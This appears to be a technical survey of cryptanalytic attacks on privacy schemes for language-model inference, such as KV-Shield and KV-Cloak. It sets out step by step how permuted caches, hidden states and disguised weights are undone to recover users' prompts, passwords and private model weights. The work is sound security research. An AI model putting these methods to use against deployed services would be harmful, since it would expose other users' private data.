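The attack works even when the tokens are shuffled, because each hidden state depends on all the tokens before it. Only one of the shuffled states could come from a text with a single token. Once the attacker has found it, only one of the remaining states matches as the second token, and so on.

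The table shows the percentage of prompts that the attack recovered without a single error.

| Layer | Gemma, not shuffled | Llama, not shuffled | Gemma, entries and tokens shuffled | Llama, entries and tokens shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 98.4 |
| 6 | 100 | 100 | 99.5 | 97.8 |
| 11 | 100 | 100 | 99.5 | 98.9 |
| 16 | 100 | 100 | 99.2 | 98.8 |
| 21 | 100 | 99.9 | 99.1 | 98.0 |
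| 26 | 100 | 99.7 | 99.0 | 97.6 |

Shuffling only the tokens had essentially no effect. When the team shuffled only the entries, the setup closest to KV-Shield, the attack recovered over 99% of prompts from the earlier layers and slightly fewer from the later ones.

Most errors in the unshuffled test came from unusual formatting, such as line breaks and hyphens, or from accidentally repeated words. In these cases the attack accepted a likely but wrong token before reaching the right one. Searching the whole vocabulary would avoid these errors but would take much longer.

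KV-Shield should be easier to attack in one respect, because all tokens in a layer share one order, whereas each token in this experiment had its own. However, an attacker has less to compare, because a cached key in Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 entries, compared with 4,096 in a hidden state. The smaller size is unlikely to protect KV-Shield, since Luo and colleagues recovered nearly everything from the same model's unshuffled keys.

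### Adding noise to a permutation

Thomas and colleagues also tested whether noise could make permutation secure. They added random numbers to Gemma's token embeddings, placed a random vector before the prompt, or stored the model's weights with fewer bits. The ROUGE-L scores below are the highest from any layer tested. The last column gives the model's score on LiveBench, a general benchmark, relative to the unchanged model.

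| Change | ROUGE-L, not shuffled | ROUGE-L, entries shuffled | LiveBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Noise, standard deviation 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 101.4% |
| Noise, standard deviation 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 5.8% |
| Random vector before the prompt | 0.93 | 0.19 | 102.9% |
| 8-bit weights | 0.89 | 0.75 | 97.6% |
| 4-bit weights | 0.88 | 0.83 | 92.2% |

The small amount of noise stops the sorting attack without measurably lowering benchmark scores, but it protects the states only while the order is secret. (Scores above 100% are within the benchmark's normal variation.) With the same noise, the attack on unshuffled states scores 0.93. An attacker on KV-Shield could get the order from the weights, which contain no noise, and then run this more successful attack. Low-precision weights, which are common on phones, help much less.

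Thomas and colleagues warn that a better attack might also defeat noise and permutation combined. *Hidden No More* (2025), the version they published at the machine-learning conference ICML, reports that the attack remains effective against various noise-based defences. It proposes a different approach, Cascade, which divides the prompt's tokens among several parties.

### PermLLM, STIP and Centaur

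Three schemes for private inference on other people's computers relied on permuted hidden states. Thomas and colleagues shuffled hidden states in the same ways and attacked those, but did not attack running copies of the schemes. They argued that their results also apply to the schemes, and the argument is stronger for two of them than for the third.

*PermLLM* (2024) uses additive secret sharing for the model's linear steps, splitting the data into random-looking shares so that neither the user nor the model's provider has all of it. Secret sharing is slow for steps such as softmax, so for those one party receives the actual numbers in shuffled order. For softmax and normalisation, the scheme shuffles both the rows and the entries within each row, as in the hardest test above.

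Thomas and colleagues conclude that any party receiving these shuffled values can recover the prompt. However, *PermLLM* gives them to the user, who already knows the prompt. Belikov and Fedotov also describe the user as the recipient, and they consider the scheme safe for public models because secret sharing hides the user's data from the provider. This seems right as long as nobody else obtains the shuffled values. Still, the attack refutes *PermLLM*'s claim that shuffled hidden states are safe to reveal.

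STIP's untrusted server receives the permuted weights and the user's permuted embeddings, but not the embedding table. However, many models, including the Gemma family, use the same matrix for the embeddings and the output layer. The server has a permuted copy of the output layer, so it can match the user's embeddings to rows of that copy by sorting the values within each vector. It can then run candidate tokens through the permuted model and compare the results with the user's hidden states. Thomas and colleagues checked the embedding tables of Gemma, Llama and Mistral models and found that every row stays unique after sorting.

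If the two matrices are different, the server can instead collect embeddings from many requests. It may not know which word each embedding stands for, but the same word always gets the same embedding, so this is a simple substitution cipher. Given enough text, the server can break it by counting how often each embedding occurs.

*CENTAUR* (2024) addresses a different leak in STIP. The permutations of queries and keys cancel in $QK^\top$, so the server sees the ordinary attention scores. One of the three attacks tested in *CENTAUR* recovered over 90% of the private data from unpermuted intermediate results, and the paper also shows examples of text recovered from $QK^\top$ alone. KV-Shield leaves the same scores on the GPU.

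Centaur hides the scores by secret-sharing them between the developer and the server. The developer still sees permuted hidden states at the nonlinear steps and has the original weights, and sorting works best under these conditions.

*CENTAUR* defends permutation by noting that less than 0.13% of entries stay in place when a vector has more than 768 of them. This percentage doesn't measure security, because an attacker who sorts the vector doesn't need any entry to stay in place. It depends only on the vector's length, since a random permutation leaves one entry in place on average, however long the vector is, and one in 768 is 0.13%. *CENTAUR* also reports that existing reconstruction attacks failed on its permuted data, but it appeared before Thomas and colleagues published the sorting attack.

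### The number of possible orders

The usual argument for permutation is that an attacker would have too many orders to try. *PermLLM* calls the number of possible orders "almost infinite". Pal and colleagues put it at about $10^{2567}$ for a vector of 1,000 entries, and add that checking them all would take far longer than the age of the universe even if every atom were a processor.

There are $10^{2567}$ possible orders, but they all give the same list after sorting, so these attacks search through tokens instead. At about 100 trials per token, a 50-token prompt takes around 5,000 trials. An attacker who wants the permutation itself can get it by comparing two lists of numbers.

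Simple substitution ciphers have the same weakness. There are about $4\times10^{26}$ ways to rearrange the alphabet, yet people solve these ciphers as puzzles because each letter keeps its frequency and its neighbours. Security depends on how many shuffles look different to the attacker, not on how many the defender can choose from, as Yi and colleagues point out about a broader group of schemes.

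STIP and Centaur also rely on a statistical result about distance correlation, which measures how strongly two sets of data depend on each other. On average, a random projection of a vector that has been permuted has no higher distance correlation with the original vector than a projection of that vector down to a single number does. STIP and Centaur infer that permuted states reveal less than a single number would.

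Thomas and colleagues raise three objections:

- A single number can reveal a lot when the attacker has a list of candidates. A 32-bit number has room for far more than the 17 bits needed to pick out a token.
- Low distance correlation doesn't mean that a value is hard to reconstruct. They prove this with pairs of variables in which the less correlated pair is easier to reconstruct within a given error.
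- The result covers one vector at a time. In a language model, each hidden state also depends on earlier tokens, which is why the attacker can confirm the text step by step.

A permutation that shuffles all the entries of all the tokens together remains unbroken, because the attacker can no longer tell which numbers belong to the same vector. *PermLLM* uses this kind of permutation for steps that process each number independently. KV-Shield cannot use it because attention has to keep the vectors of different tokens separate.

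### Reading the layer input

An attacker who can read hidden states can recover the prompt without the cache. KV-Shield leaves the layer input $x$, and probably the restored attention output, on the GPU in normal order. An attacker who has one layer's inputs for every token of the prompt can run Thomas and colleagues' attack for unshuffled states, which recovered 99.7 to 100% of their test prompts.

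A single layer input can also reveal the permutation, because the attacker can compute the unshuffled value from it and compare that with the shuffled one in the cache. This is the known-text attack, except that the attacker doesn't have to know the text. An attacker who misses the user's prompt but captures one layer input while the model is writing its answer could use the recovered permutation to unscramble the prompt's entries in the same layer of the cache.

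### Do secret weights help?

So far the attacker has had the original weights, as in KV-Shield's threat model, where the malicious program identifies the open model the victim is using. But a company might fine-tune an open model on private data and ship only a disguised version. Research on protecting such models from theft shows how well permutation hides their weights.

Yang and colleagues describe TransLinkGuard, a scheme to prevent model theft that rearranges the weights of a model's fully connected layers. A TEE rearranges the intermediate results to match. The attacker is the phone's owner, who can read everything outside the TEE but doesn't have the fine-tuned weights.

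The owner can usually download the public model that the company started from, though. Fine-tuning changes weights only slightly, so each column points in nearly the same direction as before. If fine-tuning changes a public column from (3, 4) to (3.1, 3.9), the cosine of the angle between the two versions is 0.9996, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The cosine between the fine-tuned column and an unrelated one, (4, −3), is 0.03. Multiplying a column by a secret positive number doesn't change its direction, and permuting the columns changes only its position.

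*Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, USENIX Security 2025) presents an attack called ArrowMatch that uses this similarity. It compares the directions of the disguised columns with those of the columns in the public model. In tests on four language models and five disguising schemes, it recovered the private weights with over 98% accuracy. The copied models performed about as well as if the weights had been unprotected.

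To stop ArrowMatch, the same team proposed ArrowCloak, which changes the directions before shuffling. It combines the columns into a secret vector $m$ and turns each column $w_i$ into

$$\bar w_i = p_i w_i + q_i m$$

with secret numbers $p_i$ and $q_i$. The TEE can correct the GPU's results cheaply, because it has to multiply the layer's input by only one extra vector.

In *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) broke ArrowCloak by exploiting its use of the same $m$ for all columns. When the added vectors are large enough, the disguised columns vary most along $m$. The attacker finds that direction with singular value decomposition, a standard matrix calculation, and removes it from both the disguised and the public columns. The remaining parts are again similar enough to match. The attacker then estimates $p_i$ and $q_i$ for each column and reconstructs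 the private weights.

The attack recovered 99.92 to 100% of the column order in six tests with different models and tasks. The reconstructed classifiers for text and images gave the same answer as the originals on 94.39 to 99.54% of inputs. Liu and colleagues needed no access to the running model and no training data.

ArrowCloak's designers based their mathematical argument for its security on Learning with Errors (LWE), the problem of finding a secret from many slightly wrong linear equations in modular arithmetic. Cryptographers believe LWE is hard, but to rely on that, the designers would have had to show that anyone who can break ArrowCloak can also solve LWE. According to Liu and colleagues, the designers only rewrote ArrowCloak's formula to look like LWE, which does not show that breaking it is hard. The numbers involved also do not have the random distribution that LWE requires.

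Using more secret vectors protects the weights better than it protects the order, which is the entire secret in KV-Shield. With 64 vectors instead of one, the reconstructed BERT model agreed with the original on 95.53% of inputs. With 512, agreement fell to 48.05%, but the attack still recovered 99.98% of the column order.

Changing the disguise regularly doesn't necessarily help either. Zhou and colleagues assume that the TEE draws new secrets every few rounds, which gives the attacker several disguised copies of the same weights. Their attack, Collapse, lines up these copies and removes what differs, then corrects most of the remaining errors by fine-tuning on a small amount of data. It works on ArrowCloak and two other recent schemes, TSQP and LoRO.

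These attackers wanted a working copy of the model, but KV-Shield's attacker could use the same matching to find $R$. Keeping a fine-tuned model private therefore adds little protection if its public parent is available and the attacker can read the permuted weights. An attacker who can't read them can still try running candidate tokens through the parent, as Luo and colleagues did with unshuffled caches.

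The attack would be much harder if the model's weights were unrelated to those of any public model. But an attacker who can read the permuted weights on the phone and the unpermuted embeddings doesn't need to find $R$. The attacker can multiply a candidate token's normalised embedding by $W_vR$ and compare the result directly with the cached value, since both are in the same secret order.

Even an attacker with none of the weights could learn something from the cached values. With a fixed $R$, a token in most current models still has the same first-layer value wherever it occurs, so the cached first-layer values are another substitution cipher. An attacker with enough of them could start by counting how often each one repeats.

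### What could the malicious app read?

In their objection, Belikov and Fedotov assume the attacker can watch the weights load. The app in Yang and colleagues' threat model can read only the data that passes through the GPU's fast local memory, and the amounts of data it would need to undo the permutation vary widely. The table's figures are based on LLaMA-2-7B's dimensions, with numbers stored in 16 bits.

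| Attack | Data needed | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing weights | 16 entries from each column of one permuted matrix | 128 KiB |
| Known text | First-layer value of one known token | 8 KiB |
| Sorting | First-layer values of a 1,000-token conversation | about 8 MB |
| Reading the layer input | One input and its cached value | 16 KiB |

The app may well collect enough of the weights. When a GPU processes a long prompt, it uses each weight for many tokens, so efficient code often copies blocks of the weight matrix into local memory. When it generates one token at a time, it uses each weight only once and has less reason to copy it. Even so, the LeftoverLocals team collected about 80 MB of weights from llama.cpp. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work on leaks from the texture memory of mobile GPUs, where a program might also keep weights.

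An attacker can work out where an unlabeled stolen tile belongs. Suppose the tile contains 16 consecutive entries from each of 64 columns. If tiles start at every sixteenth row, the query, key and value matrices of LLaMA-2-7B contain about 100 million such stretches of 16 entries. With a lookup table of these stretches, the attacker could identify each column. Even with 4-bit weights, 16 entries can contain up to 64 bits of information, and 27 bits are enough to distinguish 100 million stretches.

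The attacker also gets many chances to capture the weights, because the GPU uses the same permuted weights for every token. A 500-token answer gives 500 chances in each layer. If each capture contained a random one of the 64 groups of columns in a matrix, about 300 captures would cover them all. The attacker might need fewer, since half the entries of a head would probably be enough to recognise a token.

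An attacker would face practical obstacles. The app that Yang and colleagues describe runs its monitoring jobs after the attention step, by which time the attention code may have overwritten the weights. The jobs would have to run right after the GPU computes the queries, keys and values, and the app might not be able to time them that precisely. Some programs may also keep weights out of local memory.

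The other attacks don't require seeing the permuted weights. By assumption, the attacking app can read cached keys and values from local memory and knows which public model produced them. That is enough for the known-text and sorting attacks, provided the app captures the right parts of the cache. KV-Shield therefore appears to fail against the attacker in its own threat model.

No one seems to have published a measured attack on KV-Shield. Belikov and Fedotov give only an argument, Thomas and colleagues tested hidden states, and Yi and colleagues tested other schemes. A test would be fairly simple on GPT-2, where KV-Shield's algebra works if the permutation keeps heads intact. GPT-2 adds position information before the first layer, so the attacker could not use one dictionary for the whole text. The order of the cache gives each token's position, however, so the attacker could compute the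 candidates for that position and sort them as before.

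## Do secret mixing and fresh shuffling repair the scheme?

KV-Cloak fixes two of KV-Shield's faults. It gives correct answers in models with RoPE, and an attacker can no longer recognise a token by sorting the entries of its cached vector. Luo, Shao and colleagues, from Zhejiang University and Huawei, presented the scheme at the security conference NDSS in February 2026. Nine months later, Yi and colleagues broke it with prompts that repeat a single token. For such prompts, the trillions of possible shuffles of a 16-token block give only 16 results, and the differences between these results expose secret matrices that also protect other users' text.

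### The formula, term by term

KV-Shield has the untrusted GPU compute on scrambled vectors. KV-Cloak instead runs the model inside a TEE, scrambles the cache before it leaves for ordinary memory, and unscrambles it when it comes back. It works on blocks of tokens, as the serving engine vLLM does. For one attention head, the keys in a block form a matrix $K$ with one row per token and one column per entry. A block usually has $b=16$ tokens, and a key in LLaMA-3.1-8B has $d=128$ entries. The untrusted memory receives

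$$K' = SP(K+A)M$$

| Symbol | Size | What it does | When it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $M$ | $d \times d$ | Blends the entries within each token's vector | Stays the same |
| $A$ | $b \times d$ | Adds a marker of very large numbers | Stays the same |
| $P$ | $b \times b$ | Puts the tokens of the block in a random order | New for every block |
| $S$ | $b \times b$ | Blends the tokens of the block with each other | Stays the same |

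Values go through the same steps. Each layer and each key-value head has its own secrets, one set for the keys and one for the values.

### Why mixing alone fails

Luo and colleagues first consider a simpler scheme, $K'=SKM$. It already defeats sorting and dictionary lookups, because every stored number combines entries from all 16 tokens. They reject it because an attacker who can submit prompts and see the resulting cache can work out both matrices.

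The first-layer values show how. Suppose the attacker submits two prompts that differ only in the third token of a block. The two value matrices then differ only in their third row, by a known vector $\delta$. After mixing, the difference between the stored blocks is

$$\Delta V' = S\,\Delta V\,M = s_3\,(\delta M)$$

where $s_3$ is the third column of $S$. Every row of this difference is a multiple of the same vector, $\delta M$, and the multiples are the entries of $s_3$. Repeating this for the other 15 positions gives the rest of $S$, and different choices of token give $M$. One scale factor remains unknown, but it doesn't matter, because doubling $S$ and halving $M$ leaves the product unchanged.

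Luo and colleagues describe the attack using differences that have a single nonzero entry and estimate that it takes about $b^2d+bd^2$ operations. For LLaMA-3.1-8B that is about 295,000 operations, which any computer can do in an instant.

### A fresh shuffle and a marker

To prevent this, KV-Cloak draws a new permutation $P$ for every block. The difference between two stored blocks is now $S(P_1K_1-P_2K_2)M$, and the attacker knows neither permutation, so changing one token no longer isolates one column of $S$.

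The model can use the shuffled block as it is. Attention computes a weighted sum of the tokens' values, so their order doesn't matter. RoPE has already rotated each key according to its position, so a key keeps its position information when it moves. The keys and values of a block must use the same $P$ so that each key stays with its value. The TEE can therefore discard $P$, and the cache takes no extra space.

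$P$ offers less protection than a one-time pad, although Luo and colleagues call it one. A one-time pad is a random key as long as the message, and it hides everything about the message except its length. A random order of 16 rows contains about 44 bits of randomness, whereas the 2,048 numbers it is meant to protect take up 32,768 bits at 16 bits each.

The scheme includes the marker $A$ because shuffling has no effect when all the rows are the same, as can happen when a text repeats one token. The marker adds numbers much larger than any real entry, so that even identical rows become distinguishable. Its entries are drawn between $3\theta$ and $4\theta$, where $\theta$ is the largest absolute value in the cache when the model is run on a short excerpt from an essay. When a block comes back, the TEE undoes $S$, looks for the unusually large numbers, and subtracts the marker from wherever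 the shuffle put it.

The marker can cover just part of the block. The version Yi and colleagues tested adds it to a single row, which reveals to the TEE where that row went but not the order of the other 15.

### Folding the mixing matrix into the weights

Multiplying by $M$ is the most expensive step, and KV-Cloak does most of it in advance. It uses one matrix for the keys, $M_1$, and another for the values, $M_2$, and changes each head's weights once:

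$$W_q \to W_q(M_1^{-1})^\top,\quad W_k \to W_kM_1,\quad W_v \to W_vM_2,\quad W_o \to M_2^{-1}W_o$$

Without RoPE, the attention scores stay the same for any invertible $M_1$:

$$q(M_1^{-1})^\top (kM_1)^\top = q(M_1^{-1})^\top M_1^\top k^\top = qk^\top$$

The output weights cancel $M_2$ in the same way. The TEE then has to handle only the marker, the shuffle and $S$ while the model runs.

RoPE makes this harder for the keys. The folded weights produce $xW_kM_1R_i$, where $R_i$ is the rotation at position $i$, but the scheme needs $xW_kR_iM_1$. The two agree only if $M_1R_i=R_iM_1$ at every position. KV-Shield's permutations fail this test, as explained earlier. KV-Cloak passes it by building $M_1$ from blocks that act on the same pairs of entries as RoPE:

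$$\begin{pmatrix}t&-u\\u&t\end{pmatrix} = r\begin{pmatrix}\cos\varphi&-\sin\varphi\\\sin\varphi&\cos\varphi\end{pmatrix}, \qquad r=\sqrt{t^2+u^2}$$

Each block rotates its pair by a secret angle $\varphi$ and scales it by $r$. Two rotations of the same pair can be applied in either order, and scaling doesn't change the angle. If RoPE rotates a pair by 57° and the secret angle is 30°, the pair ends up rotated by 87° whichever comes first. Luo and colleagues also solve the equations for a general matrix and find that no other form gives the same result in either order.

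This restriction makes $M_1$ much weaker than a general mixing matrix. A head of 128 entries has 64 secret angles, and a pure rotation leaves the length of each pair unchanged. An attacker could still compare those 64 lengths if $S$ did not mix the tokens. RoPE isn't applied to the values, so $M_2$ could have been any invertible matrix, but Luo and colleagues gave it the same form. They also limited the stretching so that the marker would remain recognisable.

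### KV-Cloak in its designers' tests

Luo and colleagues tried their inversion, collision and injection attacks on caches protected by KV-Cloak. Across six models, the reconstructed text scored at most 0.113 on BERTScore and 0.068 on ROUGE-L, about what they would expect from comparing the prompt with random text.

Luo and colleagues compared KV-Cloak with differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit how much any one input can affect the result. The parameter $\varepsilon$ sets this limit. Smaller values give stronger privacy, and 1 and 10 are conventional settings. Even at $\varepsilon=10^7$, the noise reduced LLaMA-3.2-1B's reading score to zero, so they used $\varepsilon=10^8$, which offers no meaningful privacy guarantee. The table shows the results for LLaMA-3.1-8B, with attack results given as BERTScores.

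| Measure | No protection | KV-Cloak | Noise, $\varepsilon=10^8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, general knowledge | 0.668 | 0.668 | 0.283 |
| SQuAD, reading | 0.708 | 0.709 | 0.026 |
| Enhanced collision, first / middle / last layer | 1.000 / 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.041 / 0.041 / 0.041 | 0.639 / 0.986 / 0.999 |
| Injection | 0.616 | 0.084 | 0.115 |
| Added time per GB of cache | none | 15.41 ms | 4.88 ms |

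The noise ruined the model's answers and still left most of the text readable from the middle and last layers. With KV-Cloak, MMLU scores were identical to three decimal places on all six models, and SQuAD scores changed by at most 0.006.

The 15.41 milliseconds are 0.45% of the time the model takes to compute the same cache from the prompt. Without folding, the overhead is 1.53%. AES encryption took nearly as long as computing the cache, though that comparison depends heavily on how the encryption is implemented.

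KV-Cloak seems to be slower on short requests than the time per gigabyte suggests. Yi and colleagues timed the version without folding on LLaMA-3.1-8B. Protecting a cache took 32 to 33 milliseconds and restoring it took 50 to 52, whether the prompt had 32 tokens or 767. Even the largest of these caches takes up only about 0.2 GB in 32-bit numbers, so most of that time must be fixed overhead.

The secrets for LLaMA-3.1-8B take up 898 KB, small enough for a phone's secure memory. Luo and colleagues' size formula gives $b^2+\tfrac32d+1 = 449$ numbers for the keys or values of each head. This total matches 256 entries for $S$, 64 angles for $M$, a single marker row of 128 entries, and one more number.

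### Is KV-Cloak really lossless?

Yi and colleagues found larger errors than the benchmark scores suggest. They restored protected caches, continued the text one to three tokens at a time, and compared the model's raw output scores with those of an unprotected run. With 32-bit numbers, the scores were close enough to pass in about 65% of continuations. Nearly all the failures occurred when a block contained both real tokens and the filler that servers add to make prompts equally long. With 16-bit numbers, about 1% passed, even though the test allowed a larger error.

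Rounding may explain the 16-bit result. If the largest key entry is 100, the marker's entries are between 300 and 400, and $S$ spreads them over all 16 rows as numbers of very roughly 75 to 100. In the bfloat16 format, numbers of that size are half a unit apart, so smaller details of the real keys disappear, and "lossless" describes the algebra better than the 16-bit software. A model can still answer MMLU questions correctly without those details, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other.

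### The argument from 16 factorial

Luo and colleagues ran attacks designed for unprotected caches. These attacks compare the stored numbers with keys that an ordinary model would produce, so they predictably fail once secret matrices have mixed those numbers. An attacker who knows how KV-Cloak works would target the matrices instead.

Luo and colleagues only estimate that this attacker would need about $(b^2d+bd^2)\cdot b!$ operations to find the secrets, because the attacker has to repeat the attack on $SKM$ for every possible shuffle. For a block of 16 tokens, $b!$ is about $2.1\times10^{13}$.

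Even if this were right, it would not be enough at the usual block size. The formula gives about $6\times10^{18}$ operations for LLaMA-3.1-8B, which a GPU performing 100 trillion operations per second would finish in about 17 hours. Blocks of 32 tokens would make a search infeasible, since $32!$ is about $2.6\times10^{35}$. But an attacker doesn't need to search through the shuffles at either block size.

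### Twenty-four shuffles, four outputs

If the attacker fills a block with one repeated token, all rows of the value matrix are equal in the first layer, where a value depends only on the token. Shuffling then changes only the position of the marker, which can be in any of $b$ rows, so the stored block has $b$ possible versions instead of $b!$.

A block with four tokens and two entries per value shows this in full. Let the repeated token's value, after multiplication by $M$, be $w=(1,2)$. Let the marker be $a=(8,6)$. Adding it to one of the rows gives $(9,8)$. The four columns of $S$ are (½, ½, ½, ½), (½, −½, ½, −½), (½, ½, −½, −½) and (½, −½, −½, ½).

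There are 24 ways to shuffle four rows, and each row holds the marker in six of them.

| Marker's row | Rows after shuffling | Rows that the attacker sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (9, 8), (1, 2), (1, 2), (1, 2) | (6, 7), (4, 3), (4, 3), (4, 3) |
| 2 | (1, 2), (9, 8), (1, 2), (1, 2) | (6, 7), (−4, −3), (4, 3), (−4, −3) |
| 3 | (1, 2), (1, 2), (9, 8), (1, 2) | (6, 7), (4, 3), (−4, −3), (−4, −3) |
| 4 | (1, 2), (1, 2), (1, 2), (9, 8) | (6, 7), (−4, −3), (−4, −3), (4, 3) |

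The same thing happens on a larger scale with 16 tokens per block. About 21 trillion shuffles produce only 16 outputs, and each output results from about 1.3 trillion shuffles.

### From the outputs to the secrets

If $u$ is the sum of the columns of $S$ and $s_j$ is its $j$th column, the stored block with the marker in row $j$ is

$$C_j = uw + s_ja$$

The first term is the same in every version, so it cancels when the attacker subtracts one version from another:

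$$C_i-C_j=(s_i-s_j)\,a$$

Every row of this difference is a multiple of the marker. In the example, subtracting the second version from the first leaves (0, 0), (8, 6), (0, 0), (8, 6), which gives the marker's direction. Luo and colleagues chose an orthogonal $S$ to limit rounding errors, so its columns have length one and are at right angles to each other. The total size of the difference is therefore $\sqrt2$ times the length of the marker. Here it is $\sqrt{200}$, so the marker has length 10. Because all the marker's entries are positive, it must be (8, 6) rather than (−8, −6).

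In the example, the attacker can get the rest from the average of the four versions, which is (6, 7) followed by three rows of zeros. The marker spends an equal share of the time in each row, so the average is

$$\bar C=u\left(w+\frac{a}{b}\right)$$

Because $S$ is orthogonal, $u$ has length $\sqrt b=2$, and it must be (2, 0, 0, 0) or its negative. The first gives $w+a/4$ = (3, 3.5), and subtracting (2, 1.5) leaves $w=(1,2)$. The second gives $w$ = (−5, −5). The attacker can rule out the second because $M$ only rotates, so $w$ must have the same length as the token's ordinary value, which anyone can compute from the public weights.

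An attacker who knows $u$, $w$ and $a$ can find each column of $S$. For example, subtracting $uw$ from the second version leaves the rows (4, 3), (−4, −3), (4, 3) and (−4, −3). These are the marker multiplied by ½, −½, ½ and −½, and those four multipliers are the second column of $S$.

The attacker now only has to find $M$. If the token's ordinary value is (2, −1) and the attacker has found (1, 2), then $M$ rotates this pair by 90°. A real head has 64 pairs, and one known token gives all 64 angles. A general matrix $M_2$ would require about 128 different known tokens, which would make the attack longer but probably not much harder.

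Luo and colleagues added the marker to protect repeated text, but it helps the attacker because the changes it causes reveal $S$. Without the marker, a repeated token would produce only one output, $uw$, which reveals the sum of the columns of $S$ but not the columns themselves.

### Collecting all sixteen versions

The attacker can't choose the shuffle and has to wait until every version has appeared, like someone completing a set of collectible cards from random packs. With 16 versions, the wait averages 54 blocks, or about 870 tokens.

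Yi and colleagues tested the attack on Qwen2.5-0.5B with 100 different sets of secrets. The attack never worked with prompts of up to 512 tokens. It recovered the secrets of both value heads in 60 cases with 1,024 tokens and in all 100 with 2,048 tokens. The calculation succeeded whenever all the versions had appeared.

The repeated text has to become a single repeated token, so some words won't work because the tokenizer may merge them. Most models put a special token at the start, so the attacker discards the first block. Rounding makes copies of the same version differ slightly, but this caused no confusion because the gaps between versions were more than 1,300 times as large as the gaps between copies.

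A service could refuse prompts that repeat one token thousands of times. The attacker could then spread the repetition over many shorter requests and pool their blocks, as long as the secrets are the same for all of them.

A complete calibration took 0.85 seconds for a Qwen model and 1.85 seconds for a Llama model, not counting one-time preparation such as loading the model and building the dictionary of token values.

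### Reading other people's prompts

The attacker can now unscramble any other block that uses the same secrets. The marker may be in any of 16 rows, so the attacker tries all 16. For each guess, the attacker subtracts the marker, undoes $S$ and $M$, and looks up the resulting rows in the dictionary. When the guess is right, every row closely matches a token. The attacker learns which tokens are in the block and how often each occurs, but not their order, because $P$ is new each time.

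Yi and colleagues ran KV-Cloak's official code on eleven models from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and TinyLlama families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They also tried other block sizes on one model, for a total of thirteen configurations. They attacked 3,000 real English prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The attack recovered every token in every complete block. They report 116,571,072 correct matches and no errors, though this counts each token once per head for each of two shuffles in each configuration. They left out the incomplete block at the end of a prompt, which can contain up to 15 tokens.

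The attack recovered every token with five different sets of secrets, with $M$ folded into the weights, and with caches taken from a running vLLM server. KV-Cloak can stretch the vectors as well as rotate them, so Yi and colleagues added a step to the attack to estimate the stretching, and it still succeeded.

### Putting the tokens back in order

To get readable text, the attacker has to put each block of 16 tokens in order. Yi and colleagues used Qwen2.5-0.5B to find the most plausible order for each block, given the text reconstructed so far. They tried this on 602 of the prompts.

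| Method | Tokens in the right place | Prompts fully correct | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, with earlier text | 28.6% | 1 of 602 | 0.947 |
| Language model, each block alone | 11.7% | 0 of 602 | 0.927 |
| Random order within each block | 7.7% | 0 of 602 | 0.817 |

The similarity score measures how close two texts are in meaning, with 1 for identical texts. The right words in random order already score 0.817, so a score of 0.947 is less impressive than it sounds. The attacker would know the user's topic and words, but would often get the sentences wrong.

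A better language model would probably improve the order, since Qwen2.5-0.5B is tiny by current standards. Yi and colleagues also tried two GPT models, which fully restored at most 4 of the 602 prompts. However, those models received a single list of tokens for the whole prompt, which is much harder to put in order than a separate list for every 16 tokens.

The keys might reveal the exact order of the tokens. A first-layer key encodes its token's position, so an attacker who could unscramble the keys would only have to check which of 16 rotations fits each token. The repeated-token trick does not work on keys, because RoPE makes them differ from row to row. But keys and values share the same shuffle, so an attacker who has broken the values can submit a prompt with 16 different tokens, see where each one ended up, and learn the shuffle of the keys up to a fixed reordering. That would leave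 essentially the $SKM$ problem that Luo and colleagues showed to be easy. Yi and colleagues attacked only the values, and nobody seems to have tested this extension.

### Finding a password

An attacker who wants a particular detail may not need to know the order. Yi and colleagues wrote 100 requests, such as a request to update a password. Each contained a password, card number, social security number, medical record number, name or address. The attacker knew the rest of the request and had a list of 100 candidates for the missing detail, one of which was correct.

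The program chose the candidate whose tokens best matched the recovered ones. The correct candidate had the highest score in 95 cases. In the other five, it tied with one alternative that had the same tokens in a different order. Breaking ties at random gives an expected success rate of 97.5%, compared with 1% for guessing.

This result depends on the attacker having a list. An attacker could plausibly have one for the names of a company's customers, but not for card numbers. Without a list, the attacker would get the pieces of a card number but still have to put them in order. A language model can't help with that, because one order of digits is as plausible as another.

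### Counting what the attacker can tell apart

As Yi and colleagues argue, only shuffles that the attacker can tell apart add security, and their number depends on the input. If a block contains groups of $n_1, n_2, \dots$ identical rows, the number of different orders is

$$\frac{b!}{n_1!\,n_2!\cdots}$$

Four different rows can appear in 24 orders. If two of the rows are the same, there are only 12 distinct orders, and if three are the same, there are 4. Yi and colleagues counted the same numbers in a test with blocks of four. An attacker who chooses the input can pick the case with the fewest orders.

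They found the same collapse in PermLLM and in a token-shuffling scheme by Thomas and colleagues. In both, one special token at the start took the place of the marker and left $b$ distinguishable arrangements. They did not recover secrets or text from either scheme, so this result shows a weakness rather than a complete break.

One might try to repair KV-Cloak by giving the marker a different row for every token. A repeated token would then produce all $16!$ outputs. It is doubtful that this would be enough, because some properties of a block are the same for every shuffle. Since $S$ and $P$ are both orthogonal, they cancel in the product

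$$K'^\top K' = M^\top (K+A)^\top(K+A)M$$

An attacker can compute the left side from a single stored block, and neither the shuffle nor $S$ has any effect on it.

Yi and colleagues measured how much an attacker can learn from such properties in a variant that rotates and rescales the values. The attacker skipped the calibration and compared the eigenvalues of $VV^\top$, which rotations leave unchanged, with those of 100 candidate texts. The attack identified the right text in 43% of cases for a Qwen model and 67% for a Llama model. Rescaling changes the eigenvalues, so rotations alone might leak more.

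### What happens when the secrets change

The attacker's estimates are useful only within one secret epoch, the period during which $S$, $M$ and the marker stay the same. When Yi and colleagues replaced all three but kept the attacker's old estimates, the share of recovered tokens fell from 100% to 0.412%. In the password test, the attacker did no better than guessing.

Replacing only $S$ and the marker worked nearly as well, with 1.747% of tokens recovered. This is more practical because $M$ can stay in the model's weights. Restored caches were about as accurate as before the change.

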